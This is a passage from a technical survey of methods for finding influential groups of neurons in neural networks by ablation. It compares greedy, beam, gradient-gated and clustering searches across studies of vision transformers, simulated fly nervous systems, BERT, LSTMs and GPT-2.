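Greedy search becomes practical for neurons if the researcher restricts which groups it may build. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for a path, which is a group with exactly one MLP neuron from each layer. Vision transformers are image models built like the language models discussed above. One model they tested, ViT-B-16, has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, which gives about 7 × 10⁴¹ possible paths.

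The search goes through the layers in order. In the first layer, it scores every neuron and keeps the best. In the second, it scores every neuron jointly with the one it has already kept, and so on to the last layer. It scores 36,864 candidates instead of all 7 × 10⁴¹ possible groups with one neuron per layer.

Wang and colleagues compute the joint score from gradients rather than by ablation. They scale the activations of the chosen neurons from zero up to their normal values in 20 steps. At each step, they compute the gradient, which is how fast the probability of the correct label changes with each activation. They then average the gradients over the steps and weight them by the activations.

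To test the paths, they set the chosen neurons to zero for each image and measured the change in accuracy. The table gives the change in percentage points for three ways of choosing one neuron per layer.

| Model | Largest activation | Influence Pattern | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 |
| MAE-B-16 | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 |

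Influence Pattern, an earlier method, also builds the path greedily but uses a different gradient score, so the comparison shows that the joint score is a better guide than the older one. Wang and colleagues didn't compare their paths with the most damaging path, even in a smaller pool where they could have found it, so the comparison doesn't show how close either method comes to it. Keeping several partial paths at each layer would have given at least a lower bound on the search error.

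The restriction to one neuron per layer also limits which groups the search can find. Wang and colleagues chose it to follow information through the whole network, and because single-neuron scores had picked out neurons at opposite ends of two similar models. But if C and D are in the same layer, no path contains both. If they are in different layers, the search reaches C while D is still active, so it will probably choose another neuron.

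### Greedy and beam search in a simulated fly

How much beam search improves on greedy search depends on how many groups the researcher can test. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) compared the two with equal numbers of tests. Some of their networks are simulations based on connectomes, which are maps of an animal's nerve cells and their connections. In these simulations, a neuron is a simulated nerve cell, and ablating it means holding it at zero.

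Both searches look for the smallest group of neurons that can still do a task. They start with the intact network and remove neurons as long as the damage stays within a limit, but they may not remove the neurons that receive the input or drive the muscles. The greedy search removes one neuron at a time. The beam search keeps several partial solutions, removes bundles of neurons at once, and can swap a removed neuron for one still in place.

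Mahdavi and colleagues used artificial systems of ten neurons, small enough to test every subset and know the right answer. They ran seven types of system three times each, with 200 tests per run. The greedy search found the smallest group in all 21 runs, while the beam search missed it in 11. Removing all ten neurons one by one takes at most 55 tests, so 200 was more than the greedy search needed, but the beam search used up tests on random bundles. One of the seven types contained a backup pair, but as in the six-neuron network, these pairs are easy to handle when the aim is to avoid damage.

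The beam search did better in larger networks:

| Neurons in the network | Tests allowed | Kept by greedy search | Kept by beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 38.0 | 19.7 |
| 40 | 480 | 24.0 | 6.7 |
| 60 | 60 | 58.0 | 43.3 |
| 60 | 480 | 51.0 | 21.7 |
| 2,488 (part of a fly's nerve cord) | 400 | 2,463 | 2,212 |
| 176,422 (a fly's central nervous system) | 1,200 | 176,347 | 18,845 |

In the networks of 40 and 60 neurons, both searches always kept the three neurons that generate the rhythm the task requires, but the greedy search ran out of tests before it could remove the rest. In the nerve cord, testing every candidate even once would have used up the budget of 400 tests, so the greedy search tried 16 random candidates before each removal. It made 25 removals, the most the budget allowed, so we can infer little from that number about which neurons the task requires.

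Even when a beam search removes more neurons than a greedy search, it may do no more damage than removing the same number at random. In the nerve cord, the beam search removed 276 neurons and reduced performance by 0.490, where 1 is a complete loss. Removing 276 neurons at random reduced it by 0.502. Mahdavi and colleagues attribute this to their model of the nerve cord, which had no inhibitory neurons.

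The result for the central nervous system is more convincing. Of the 18,845 neurons that the beam search kept, 18,752 were input and motor neurons that it wasn't allowed to remove. With only those, the simulation failed every time. Adding the other 93 lowered the loss from 0.746 to 0.462, while the best of twelve random sets of similar or larger size lowered it only to 0.621. Some of the search's other solutions slightly exceeded their damage limits in new runs of the simulation, which is a common problem when a search picks whatever scored best.

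A third simulation, of a walking fly, has a published solution that keeps three neurons besides the 145 input and motor neurons. After 400 tests, the beam search had kept these three plus 73 that made no difference. A method that splits large groups did better in most runs. The same circuit shows why it can be a bad idea to build a sufficient group from nothing. With only the input and motor neurons in place, the loss is 0.912, and restoring one or two of the three neurons doesn't change it. A search that adds neurons one at a time would have no evidence of progress until it had added all three.

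These experiments don't show what the beam itself contributes, because Mahdavi and colleagues never varied its width while keeping everything else the same. Removing bundles probably explains most of the difference in the larger networks, so a greedy search that removed bundles might do just as well.

### How often beam search finds the right answer

Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, varied the beam width on problems where they knew the answer. They used structural causal models, which are sets of variables where each is computed from others by a fixed rule. The task is to find every minimal set of facts that caused a given outcome, which is similar to the search problem in neural networks.

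Their standard example contains a backup pair. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so changing her throw alone makes no difference. Reyd and colleagues handle this with a definition of cause that allows some variables to be held at their actual values. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle and cancel Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause. Gong and colleagues similarly held backup heads at their original outputs.

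The beam search adds one variable at a time, either changing it or holding it fixed, and tests whether the outcome still occurs. Reyd and colleagues ran it on 300 random models with five to ten variables, which are small enough to search completely. They counted a model as solved only if the search returned exactly the right set of causes.

| Limit on the search | Models solved | Median number of tests |
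|---|---|---|
| Beam width 4 | 59% | 148 |
| Beam width 16 | 68% | 374 |
| Beam width 256 | 83% | 1,331 |
| At most 2 variables | 56% | 70 |
| At most 3 variables | 76% | 250 |
| At most 5 variables | 95% | 935 |
| None | 100% | 1,342 |

A beam of width 256 took almost as many tests as the complete search in the median model, and still failed on 17% of the models. Testing every combination of up to three variables solved more models than a beam of width 16 and used fewer tests.

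The beam search did poorly partly because its only score was whether the outcome still occurred, so all combinations that failed to prevent it tied, just as C, D and F tie at zero. A graded measure of damage would help with neurons whose effects build up gradually, but not with a backup pair. The test is also stricter than a search for one damaging group, since missing a single cause counts as failure.

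Beam search did well when it had a better way to score combinations and an easier task. In a model of attackers trying to steal a computer's master key, Reyd and colleagues looked for just one cause of the smallest size, and scored combinations by how many of the variables were still switched on. Narrow beams became less accurate as the number of attackers grew, but a beam of width 256 stayed accurate up to 15 attackers, the most they tried.

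Their second method got much better results in that model by using the rules' structure. It first searches only the variables that directly determine the outcome, then the variables that determine those, and so on. With ten attackers, it found all the causes in just over a second. Researchers also know which neurons in a language model feed into which, but each neuron has far more inputs than a variable in these models. One coordinate of a layer's output in BERT-base depends on all 768 coordinates of the layer before, and trying every combination of them would take more than 10²³¹ tests.

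## Learning which neurons to remove by gradient descent

A greedy search in BERT-base needs 9,984 ablations to choose its first neuron because it tries the candidates one at a time. Gradient descent instead gives each neuron a gate, a number between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the neuron alone and 1 removes it. At each step, one backward pass computes how the damage would change if each gate rose slightly, and the search adjusts all the gates accordingly. Because one pass covers every gate, a step takes about as long for ten thousand neurons as for a hundred.

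If only damage counted, the search could simply remove nearly everything. It therefore also pays a price for each neuron it removes.

### The six-neuron network with gates

Let *a* to *f* be the probabilities of removing A to F, each independently of the others. The expected damage is 4*a* + 3*b* − 3*ab* + 10*cd* + 2*e*. The term −3*ab* comes from the overlap between A and B, and 10*cd* from the backup pair. With a price of 1.5 per neuron, the search maximizes

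4*a* + 3*b* − 3*ab* + 10*cd* + 2*e* − 1.5(*a* + *b* + *c* + *d* + *e* + *f*).

The best group is {A, C, D, E}, which does 16 damage and has a penalty of 6, for a score of 10. Whether gradient descent finds this group depends on the gates' initial values.

| Gate | Slope | All gates at 0.1 | All gates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 − 3*b* | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.5 − 3*a* | 1.2 | 0 |
| C | 10*d* − 1.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
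| D | 10*c* − 1.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The gates of C and D start at 0.1 and fall. Removing C does damage only if D is also removed, which happens a tenth of the time, so removing C adds 1 damage on average, less than the penalty of 1.5. As either gate falls, the other's slope becomes more negative, until both gates reach zero. B's gate rises at first, then falls once *a* passes 0.5. The search ends at {A, E}, with a score of 3.

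When the gates start at 0.5, removing C adds 5 damage on average, well above the penalty for removing it. Increasing either C's or D's gate now causes the other to increase, and the search ends at {A, C, D, E}.

Before the penalty is subtracted, the slopes in the table equal the scores from averaging over random groups, as described for leave-one-out. Gradient descent recomputes the slopes as the gates move, so it can drop B once A is likely to go. It can't recover C and D once their gates are near zero, because the slopes have the wrong sign there.

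The search finds the pair if its two gates start with an average above 0.15. If each gate starts at a random value between 0 and 1, this happens about 95% of the time, so a few random starts would be enough to find this pair. In a large network, though, starting the gates at 0.5 carries the same risk as averaging over random groups, because the network can stop working when half of its neurons are missing. If the gates start at 0.01, the search keeps the pair only if the penalty is below 0.1.

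### Hard concrete gates

Nobody has such a formula for a real network, so the search has to run the network with some of its neurons removed. If the search draws each gate as 0 or 1, a slight change in the probabilities usually leaves the draw unchanged, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, avoids this problem by drawing many sets of gates and making the draws that scored well more likely. It doesn't need to compute slopes through the network, but its estimates of how to change the probabilities are noisy.

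Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, offer an alternative, which they designed for shrinking networks during training. Their hard concrete gate is often exactly 0 or 1 but can also take values in between. To draw a gate *z*:

1. Draw a random number *u* between 0 and 1.
2. Compute *s* = sigmoid((log *u* − log(1 − *u*) + log α)/β), where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
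3. Stretch the result to *s*(ζ − γ) + γ, where γ is slightly below 0 and ζ slightly above 1.
4. Set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

Training adjusts α, which controls how high the gate tends to be, while β controls how often it falls strictly between 0 and 1. The randomness comes only from *u*, so for a given *u* the gate changes smoothly with α except where it stays at 0 or 1. With the common settings γ = −0.1, ζ = 1.1 and β = 0.66, a gate with log α = 0 is exactly 0 in 17% of draws and exactly 1 in another 17%. At log α = 3, it is exactly 1 in 80% of draws.

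If *h* is a neuron's activation and *r* its replacement value, the network runs on with (1 − *z*)*h* + *zr*. The price applies to the expected number of gates that are not zero, called the expected L0 penalty. For each gate, the probability of not being zero is

sigmoid(log α − β log(−γ/ζ)),

so the penalty has a slope even though a count of neurons does not. After training, a final rounding step fixes each gate at 0 or 1, which gives the group.

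### DiffMask and the words a model needs

Sajjad and colleagues' survey illustrates this approach with DiffMask, which De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues developed for language models in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020). DiffMask removes input words or hidden states, the whole activation vectors that a layer computes for each word, rather than single neurons. It aims to keep as few words as possible while preserving the prediction, so a gate of 1 here means that a word stays.

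DiffMask does not search afresh for every input. Small networks predict the gates:

1. Run the model on the full input and record its hidden states.
2. At each layer up to a chosen depth, a network with one hidden layer uses the hidden states so far to compute a vote for each word.
3. Multiply each word's votes, so that a single vote of 0 removes it.
4. Replace the removed words with a learned vector, run the model again, and compare the two outputs.

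Training adjusts the small networks and the replacement vector together to keep as few words as possible without changing the output by more than a set limit. A multiplier enforces the limit by increasing the penalty the longer the limit is exceeded.

De Cao and colleagues predict the gates to avoid what they call hindsight bias. Suppose a model has to decide whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. An exact search for the smallest sufficient input keeps a single 8, because the model gives the same answer for that 8 alone. This is a poor account of what the model does, even though the search made no error. The model gets over 99% of new lists right, so it must be counting both digits. The small networks have to predict the gates from the hidden states alone, before the outcome is known, and they learn from many examples which digits are safe to remove. They keep everything at the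 first layer, but only the 8s and 1s after the model has processed the question.

De Cao and colleagues also tested how well hard concrete gates work as a search method. They switched off the small networks and learned separate gates for each sentence given to a sentiment classifier. Each sentence had at most 25 words and so at most 33.6 million subsets of words, few enough for an exact search to find the right answers.

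| | REINFORCE | Hard concrete gates |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with an optimal solution | 8.8% | 32.7% |
| Share of chosen words that the exact solution contains | 74.7% | 81.3% |
| Share of the exact solution's words that the search chose | 80.8% | 85.9% |

The learned gates were usually close to the best set of words but missed it in two thirds of the sentences. A layer has far more neurons than the 25 words in this pool, but we can't infer from that difference how large the search error would be in a bigger pool.

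### Neurons that switch a verb or a pronoun

*Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) applies the same gates to neurons in an LSTM, an older type of language model that processes text one word at a time and carries its hidden state forward. The LSTM has 1,300 neurons in two layers of 650. Each neuron gets one gate for the whole dataset, so the method doesn't need a small network to predict the gates.

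The search looks for neurons that can flip the model's choice between two words, which are the singular and plural forms of a verb in the number agreement task, and "he" and "she" after a sentence about someone's profession in the gender task. It minimizes the ratio of the preferred word's probability to the alternative's, and succeeds when this ratio falls below 1. It also learns the replacement values, and a further penalty discourages changes to the model's other predictions.

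| Task | Where the neurons change | Choices flipped | Average number of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | At the subject only | 88.8% | 5.0 |
| Number agreement | At every earlier word | 99.3% | 3.3 |
| Gender | At the subject only | 95.8% | 5.7 |
| Gender | At every earlier word | 100% | 3.3 |

A separate comparison tested changes at a single word. Hard concrete gates flipped 92.3% of choices with an average of 4.3 neurons and took half an hour. REINFORCE with the same sparsity setting flipped 87.6% with an average of 6.0 neurons and took 3.6 hours. With a looser setting, REINFORCE flipped every choice but used 20 neurons and took 5.2 hours.

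The number of neurons found was stable, but the choice of neurons was less so. When De Cao and colleagues trained five new models from different random weights, the search found an average of 4.7 neurons, with a success rate of 88.7%. In 25 runs on number agreement with changes at every word, neurons 79, 498 and 776 appeared every time, neuron 630 in 56% of runs, neuron 988 in 44% and neuron 224 in 32%. An earlier study of the same model had already singled out 776 and 988, yet a single run of the gradient search would more likely than not have missed 988. In the gender task with changes at the subject, the search found ten different neurons across ten runs, but only three of them in every run.

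Different runs may have found equally good groups, or some may have got stuck on worse ones. Testing every group could show which, but 1,300 neurons form about 1.2 × 10¹¹ groups of four. At 1,000 tests a second, that would take almost four years, even without learning replacement values for each group.

Many of the learned values lie at or near −1 or 1, the limits for an LSTM's hidden activations. Forcing a neuron to its limit can change which verb form the model chooses, even if the model barely uses that neuron in ordinary sentences. So the experiment identifies neurons that can control the choice, which may not be the ones whose removal would do the most damage.

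*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes a benchmark by Chang and colleagues in which researchers know where a model stores certain memorized text. The paper reports that hard concrete gates were a promising way to locate the neurons, but that removing those neurons often affected other memorized text too.

### Prices, rounding and half-open gates

Even from a good starting point, the penalty for each removed neuron can rule out the group a researcher wants. In the six-neuron network, the best group is {A, C, D, E} for a penalty below 2, {A, C, D} between 2 and 4, {C, D} between 4 and 5, and no group above 5. No penalty makes a single neuron the best choice. Any penalty low enough to make A worth removing also makes C and D worth removing. To find the best group of a given size, the researcher may therefore need to limit the size explicitly instead of using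 a penalty.

Tuning the training settings also takes computation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the search over settings used 32 rounds of eight pruning runs, or 256 runs in total. The resulting circuits were much smaller than those found by ranking components by attribution scores, at every level of performance tested. A fair comparison of the two methods' speed would count all 256 runs.

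Rounding the gates after training can change which neurons are in the group. De Cao and colleagues round a gate to 1 if its average is above 0.5. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) instead rounds it to 1 if it is above zero in more than half of draws. With the common settings, a gate with log α = −1 is above zero in 64% of draws but has an average below 0.5, so the first rule rounds it to 0 and the second rounds it to 1.

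Gates between 0 and 1 cause another problem, because they give neurons activations that may never occur in normal use. Suppose C and D each send a signal of 1 to a later neuron, which works normally as long as the total is well above 0.5. Setting both gates to 0.5 halves each signal, but the total is still 1, so there is no damage, even if either gate is raised slightly. The penalty on removing neurons then pushes both gates down to zero, even from the starting point that worked before. If each gate were instead drawn as 0 or 1 with equal chances, both neurons would be missing in a quarter of the draws, and the damage would show up.

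Hard concrete gates reduce this problem because some draws remove both neurons almost completely. De Cao and colleagues also limit the expected number of half-open gates when searching for neurons. The weight-sparse study avoids half-open gates by passing each gate's parameter through a step function, which either keeps or removes each component entirely. But a step function has no useful gradient, so training needs a substitute. Louizos and colleagues note that the usual substitute, which ignores the step when computing the gradient, gives biased gradients.

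### Choosing several components at once

*Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, ACL 2026) compares a gradient search with sorting and greedy search on the same tasks. The goal is to find the group of at most *S* components that has the largest effect when its activations (or attention weights, for attention heads) are replaced with those from a different prompt. Training uses soft interventions, which mix the values from the two prompts in proportion to the gate.

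Their gates start at 0.5, and the search minimizes

1/(1 + Δ) + λ₁ × (sum of the gates) + λ₂ × (sum of *z*(1 − *z*) over the gates).

The first term turns a large effect into a small number, which keeps the gradients manageable when Δ has no upper limit. The second term penalizes open gates, and the third penalizes half-open ones, since *z*(1 − *z*) is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. The penalty weights λ₁ and λ₂ grow during training, so the gates can move fairly freely at first. The search stops when at most *S* gates are above 0.5.

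The transformation also changes which neurons are worth removing, given the penalty for each one. In the six-neuron network, removing A and E lowers the first term from 1 to 0.14. Removing C and D as well lowers it by only another 0.08, although they account for 10 of the total damage of 16. Removing C and D is then worthwhile only if the penalty per neuron is less than about 0.04.

Yan and colleagues tested attention heads on sentences that measure gender bias. The table shows the results for GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, on the WinoGender dataset.

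| Search | Effect with 10% of heads | Effect with 40% of heads | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random groups | 0.138 | 0.173 | 7.23 |
| Sorting single effects | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.76 |
| Greedy | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357.28 |
| Gradient descent | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.56 |

Gradient descent was 229 times faster than greedy search and came close to matching it. It did not find better groups than greedy search, so its search error here is at least 0.005 with 10% of heads. The penalty weights were chosen by grid search, so the speed advantage is smaller if the reported time covers only one run.

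Greedy search over neurons would have taken too long. A neuron here is one coordinate of an MLP block's output. The task uses the same profession sentences as Vig and colleagues' study. Selecting up to 5% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium by sorting gave an effect of 103, while selecting them by gradient descent gave an effect of about 68 million.

As with Vig and colleagues' results, the ratio measure exaggerates the gap. On a logarithmic scale the two effects are about 4.6 and 18, so the second is roughly four times as large. The effects are also larger than switching fully to the other prompt would produce. In GPT-2 small, gradient descent reached 8,655 by changing up to 15% of the neurons, whereas Vig and colleagues measured 112 when they changed all of them. Yan and colleagues report that about half of the components raise the measure and half lower it. A search that selects only the components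 that raise it can create a combination of activations that neither prompt produces. The search result is strong, but we may learn little from it about how the model handles ordinary sentences.

Simple sorting sometimes did better than gradient descent. When the group could contain up to 2.5% of the neurons in DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, sorting reached an effect of 14.86 and gradient descent reached 11.76. When the group could contain only one component, so that the best answer was known, gradient descent usually found it but sometimes fell slightly short. Yan and colleagues state that the method is not guaranteed to find the best group.

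They also examined why an earlier gradient method, Desiderata-based Component Masking, often failed to reach the requested group size. Many of its gates stayed well between 0 and 1, so rounding changed them a lot and could remove much of the effect. Dropping the *z*(1 − *z*) term from their own method also worsened its results.

### Letting an adversary choose the ablations

Gradient descent can search for a small sufficient group of neurons by optimizing the model's performance under ablation. Haider and colleagues searched GPT-2 for components that preserve its performance while the rest take their values from a misleading prompt. On the task of choosing between two names, they removed 73.6% of the neurons in the first part of the MLP blocks and 59.9% in the second, and the remaining circuit was still right 95.8% of the time. But its probabilities were further from the original model's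 (a KL divergence of 0.466) than those of a circuit from an earlier method that removed none of those neurons (0.169).

Haider and colleagues avoid zero and mean ablation because the search might then find a new way to solve the task instead of the mechanism the model normally uses. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a forum post that replicates the weight-sparse work, gives evidence for this concern. Its author found that zero ablation usually produced much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss, and argues that the circuits may not reflect the model's actual computations.

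This can happen when the effects of removing different neurons cancel. For example, Hadad and colleagues' network computes *v*₁ − *v*₂ + *v*₃, with *v*₁ and *v*₂ always equal. A gradient search can remove both *v*₁ and *v*₂ without changing the output, although removing either one alone would change it. With thousands of neurons to choose from, the search may find many sets of removals whose effects happen to cancel.

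A proposed safeguard is to let an adversary choose which of the neurons the search doesn't keep to ablate. The adversary uses gradient ascent on a second set of gates to look for the subset whose removal does the most damage. In the example, the adversary would remove only one of *v*₁ and *v*₂, which changes the output, so the search would have to keep both.

Without limits, the adversary could break a good circuit by exploiting random noise in individual inputs. One option is to make it apply a single set of ablations to a whole batch of inputs. The adversary may also get stuck in a local optimum, so surviving it doesn't prove that a circuit is safe, whereas Hadad and colleagues' verifier can prove this.

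The adversary would also fail to find some missing neurons. In the six-neuron network, removing more neurons never reduces the damage, so the adversary can't do more damage than the ordinary test, which removes everything outside the group. {A, B, C} would still pass, even though it lacks D. If the aim is to find the most damaging group, the other neurons stay intact, so the adversary has nothing to ablate.

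## Clustering similar neurons before removing them

Neurons that behave alike may do the same job, so a researcher can cluster them first and then ablate whole clusters. This leaves fewer combinations to test.

Clustering similar neurons first makes the search much shorter. Dalvi and colleagues sorted the 9,984 neurons of BERT-base into an average of 1,488 clusters. At 1,000 ablations a second, testing every cluster takes about 1.5 seconds. Testing every pair of clusters takes 18 minutes, compared with 14 hours for every pair of neurons.

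Dalvi and colleagues wanted to know how much of the information in a model's activations is duplicated, and whether smaller and faster classifiers could work without the duplicates. They did not ablate any neurons, although Sajjad and colleagues cite their work as an example of clustering neurons before ablation.

### From activations to clusters

Dalvi and colleagues studied BERT-base and XLNet-base, another language model with 9,984 neurons. Their method has four steps:

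1. Run the model on about 44,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks) from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with grammatical labels, and record every neuron's activation on each token.
2. Compute the Pearson correlation between the activations of each pair of neurons. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step, −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.
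3. Convert each correlation to a distance, 1 − |correlation|. Because of the absolute value, a neuron and its mirror image are at distance 0.
4. Start with every neuron in a cluster of its own. Repeatedly merge the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members, and stop when that distance exceeds a threshold, *c*ₜ.

To test the clusters, they kept one random neuron from each and discarded the others. They then trained new classifiers on the remaining neurons' activations. Four of the eleven tasks involved labelling every word, for example with its part of speech. The other seven involved judging single sentences or pairs, for example by deciding whether a film review is positive.

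The table gives averages over all eleven tasks.

| *c*ₜ | BERT: neurons kept | BERT: score | XLNet: neurons kept | XLNet: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 9,984 | 88.3% | 9,984 | 87.8% |
| 0.3 | 4,935 | 88.3% | 5,194 | 88.5% |
| 0.5 | 2,800 | 88.2% | 3,092 | 88.8% |
| 0.7 | 1,488 | 88.2% | 1,514 | 88.5% |
| 0.8 | 1,050 | 86.7% | 1,063 | 87.3% |

Dalvi and colleagues report that at *c*ₜ = 0.7 they could drop 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's with almost no loss in accuracy. XLNet's figure is higher only because it averages the four word-labelling tasks, while BERT's averages all eleven tasks. Over all eleven, the figures are 85.1% for BERT and 84.8% for XLNet. Over the four word-labelling tasks, they are 92.1% and 91.7%.

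Some classifiers improved when given fewer neurons. On one grammatical labelling task, BERT's score rose from 89.8% to 91.6% at *c*ₜ = 0.7. A classifier with thousands of inputs can be harder to train well, so when a score stays the same, easier training might be offsetting a small loss of information.

### Duplicated information and dispensable neurons

The experiment shows that the activations contain a lot of duplicated information, but not that BERT can run without 85% of its neurons. Each new classifier could learn to use the remaining neurons, whereas the later layers of a trained network can't adjust in this way.

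Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and a later neuron switches on when their total exceeds 1.5. When both are at 1, the total is 2 and the later neuron is on. A new classifier that receives only one of them can learn to give it twice the weight. If we instead ablate one of them in the original network, the total falls to 1 and the later neuron switches off, even though the remaining neuron carries the same information.

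Many of the clusters may also contain the same signal at different layers. BERT's layers add to the vector they receive, so coordinate 5 of one layer is likely to resemble coordinate 5 of the next. At *c*ₜ = 0.7, BERT has an average of 792 clusters on the word-labelling tasks, close to the 768 neurons in each layer. Dalvi and colleagues found that, at *c*ₜ = 0.3, about 95% of clusters contained only neurons from the same layer or from neighbouring layers. Matching coordinates in two layers are not backups for each other if the later one gets its value from the earlier one.

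### Two kinds of clustering

Dalvi and colleagues describe a procedure that applies hierarchical clustering to correlations, and they call it correlation clustering. That name usually refers to a different problem, which Bansal, Blum and Chawla (2004) defined in *Correlation Clustering*. In their problem, every pair of items in a graph is marked as similar or dissimilar, and the goal is to divide the items into clusters with as few disagreements as possible. A disagreement is a dissimilar pair inside a cluster or a similar pair split between two clusters.

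Some disagreements may be unavoidable. Suppose P is similar to Q and Q is similar to R, but P and R are dissimilar. Putting all three in one cluster gives one disagreement, separating R from the other two also gives one, and separating all three gives two.

Bansal and colleagues define the problem of finding the division with the fewest disagreements. This problem is NP-hard, so using it would replace one hard search with another. Hierarchical clustering is fast because it makes the best available merge at each step and never undoes one. So, like greedy search, it can make an early choice that leads to a worse result.

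The threshold *c*ₜ is also looser than Dalvi and colleagues describe. They call it the maximum distance between any two members of a cluster, but average linkage, the merging rule in step 4, limits only the average distance between the clusters being merged. At *c*ₜ = 0.7, it can merge two clusters even if the correlation between their neurons averages only 0.3. At that correlation, one neuron's activation accounts for 9% of the variance in the other's.

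A cluster can even contain two uncorrelated neurons. Suppose X has a correlation of 0.75 with Y and 0.65 with Z, while Y and Z are uncorrelated. X and Y merge first, at a distance of 0.25. Z's distances to them are 0.35 and 1, an average of 0.675, so Z joins the cluster. If Y is the only neuron kept from this cluster, the information in Z is lost unless neurons in other clusters also carry it.

### When a cluster contains the backup pair

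In the six-neuron network, clustering finds C and D if they carry the same signal and later layers need only one copy. Their correlation is close to 1, so they end up in the same cluster. If the other four neurons each form their own cluster, five ablations are enough to find {C, D} and its effect of 10.

But suppose D becomes active only when C is missing. In the intact network, D stays near zero while C varies, so their activations are uncorrelated and clustering separates them. The search then returns A, with an effect of 4. Real backups may fall between these cases, since in the self-repair experiments on GPT-2 small, some backup heads were already partly active before the ablation.

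Clustering can also group neurons with different functions, because a correlation between activations doesn't show how later layers use them. In Hadad and colleagues' example, an extreme case, *v*₁ and *v*₂ cancel out. Clustering puts them together, and removing both changes nothing, so a search over clusters would rule them out, even though the network needs each one as long as the other is present.

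A cluster whose removal does a lot of damage may still contain unnecessary neurons. If F happens to correlate with C and D, the search returns {C, D, F}, and the researcher has to test subsets of that cluster to discover that F is unnecessary.

### Removing whole clusters from image classifiers

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) removed clusters of neurons from running image classifiers. They linked neurons according to how strongly their activations correlate, then used spectral clustering to divide the resulting graph into parts with strong links inside them and weak links between them. If a cluster spanned several layers, they split it by layer and removed each part separately. They compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing each of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

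In every type of classifier they tested this way, more clusters than expected caused unusually large damage when removed. But removing a typical cluster was often no more damaging than removing a random group. The table gives their measure of the average effect, 2*x*/(*x* + μ), where *x* is the damage from removing a cluster and μ is the average damage from removing its random counterparts. A value of 1 means *x* and μ are equal.

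| Classifier | Clustering the whole network | Clustering each layer separately |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, handwritten digits | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| VGG, small photographs | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| VGG-16, large photographs | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| ResNet18, large photographs | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Only VGG-16's values are reliably above 1. The results may be mixed because removing a cluster tends to have either a large effect or none. If the cluster contains every copy of an important signal, the network loses that signal, but if copies remain elsewhere, removing the cluster has no effect. A random group instead contains a few neurons from each of many functions.

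A search succeeds if it finds just one very damaging cluster, so the most damaging clusters matter more than the average. But doing more damage than 19 random groups is weak evidence that a cluster is close to the most damaging group of its size. The test would also miss a backup pair split across two layers, because Hod and colleagues never removed a cluster's neurons from both layers at once.

They also clustered neurons by the weights that connect them, without running the network on any data. This gave similar results, so measuring correlations had no clear advantage over using the weights.

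### Grouping neurons by what their removal does

An alternative is to ablate first and cluster afterwards. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, did this with a network that guides a robot as it moves a metal loop along a curved wire. They trained the network five times from scratch. Each time, they divided the second-to-last layer into ten blocks of neurons and removed one block at a time. They recorded how each removal changed the robot's sideways movement and rotation on 24 images, which gave 48 numbers per block.

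They then sorted the 50 blocks with k-means, which groups points around a chosen number of averages. Six clusters fitted best, although they were only loosely separated, scoring 0.309 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each cluster included blocks from at least four of the five networks, which suggests that separately trained networks develop parts with similar roles. For example, removing blocks from two of the clusters made the robot move strongly to the right.

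Removing a single block never stopped a network from making a particular movement, and Lillian and colleagues conclude that the blocks work together. They could have tested this by removing all the blocks of one type from the same network, but they removed only one block at a time. They acknowledge that the division into blocks may be arbitrary. A block may therefore mix neurons whose effects cancel.

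In the six-neuron network, clustering by effect puts C, D and F in the same cluster because removing any one of them alone does no damage. Removing the whole cluster does 10 damage, but the method finds this group only because the network is so small. If 9,000 of BERT-base's neurons did no damage when removed alone, they would all fall into one cluster, and removing it would probably destroy the network without revealing which neurons matter.

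Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, looked at both kinds of grouping in three small image classifiers. They conclude that none of three measures is enough on its own to judge a neuron's importance: its activity, its preference for a particular class, or the effect of removing it. Removing small random shares of a layer barely changed accuracy, so they report results for removing half of it. In networks this robust, the effects of removing single neurons are probably mostly close to zero, so they give little basis for clustering.

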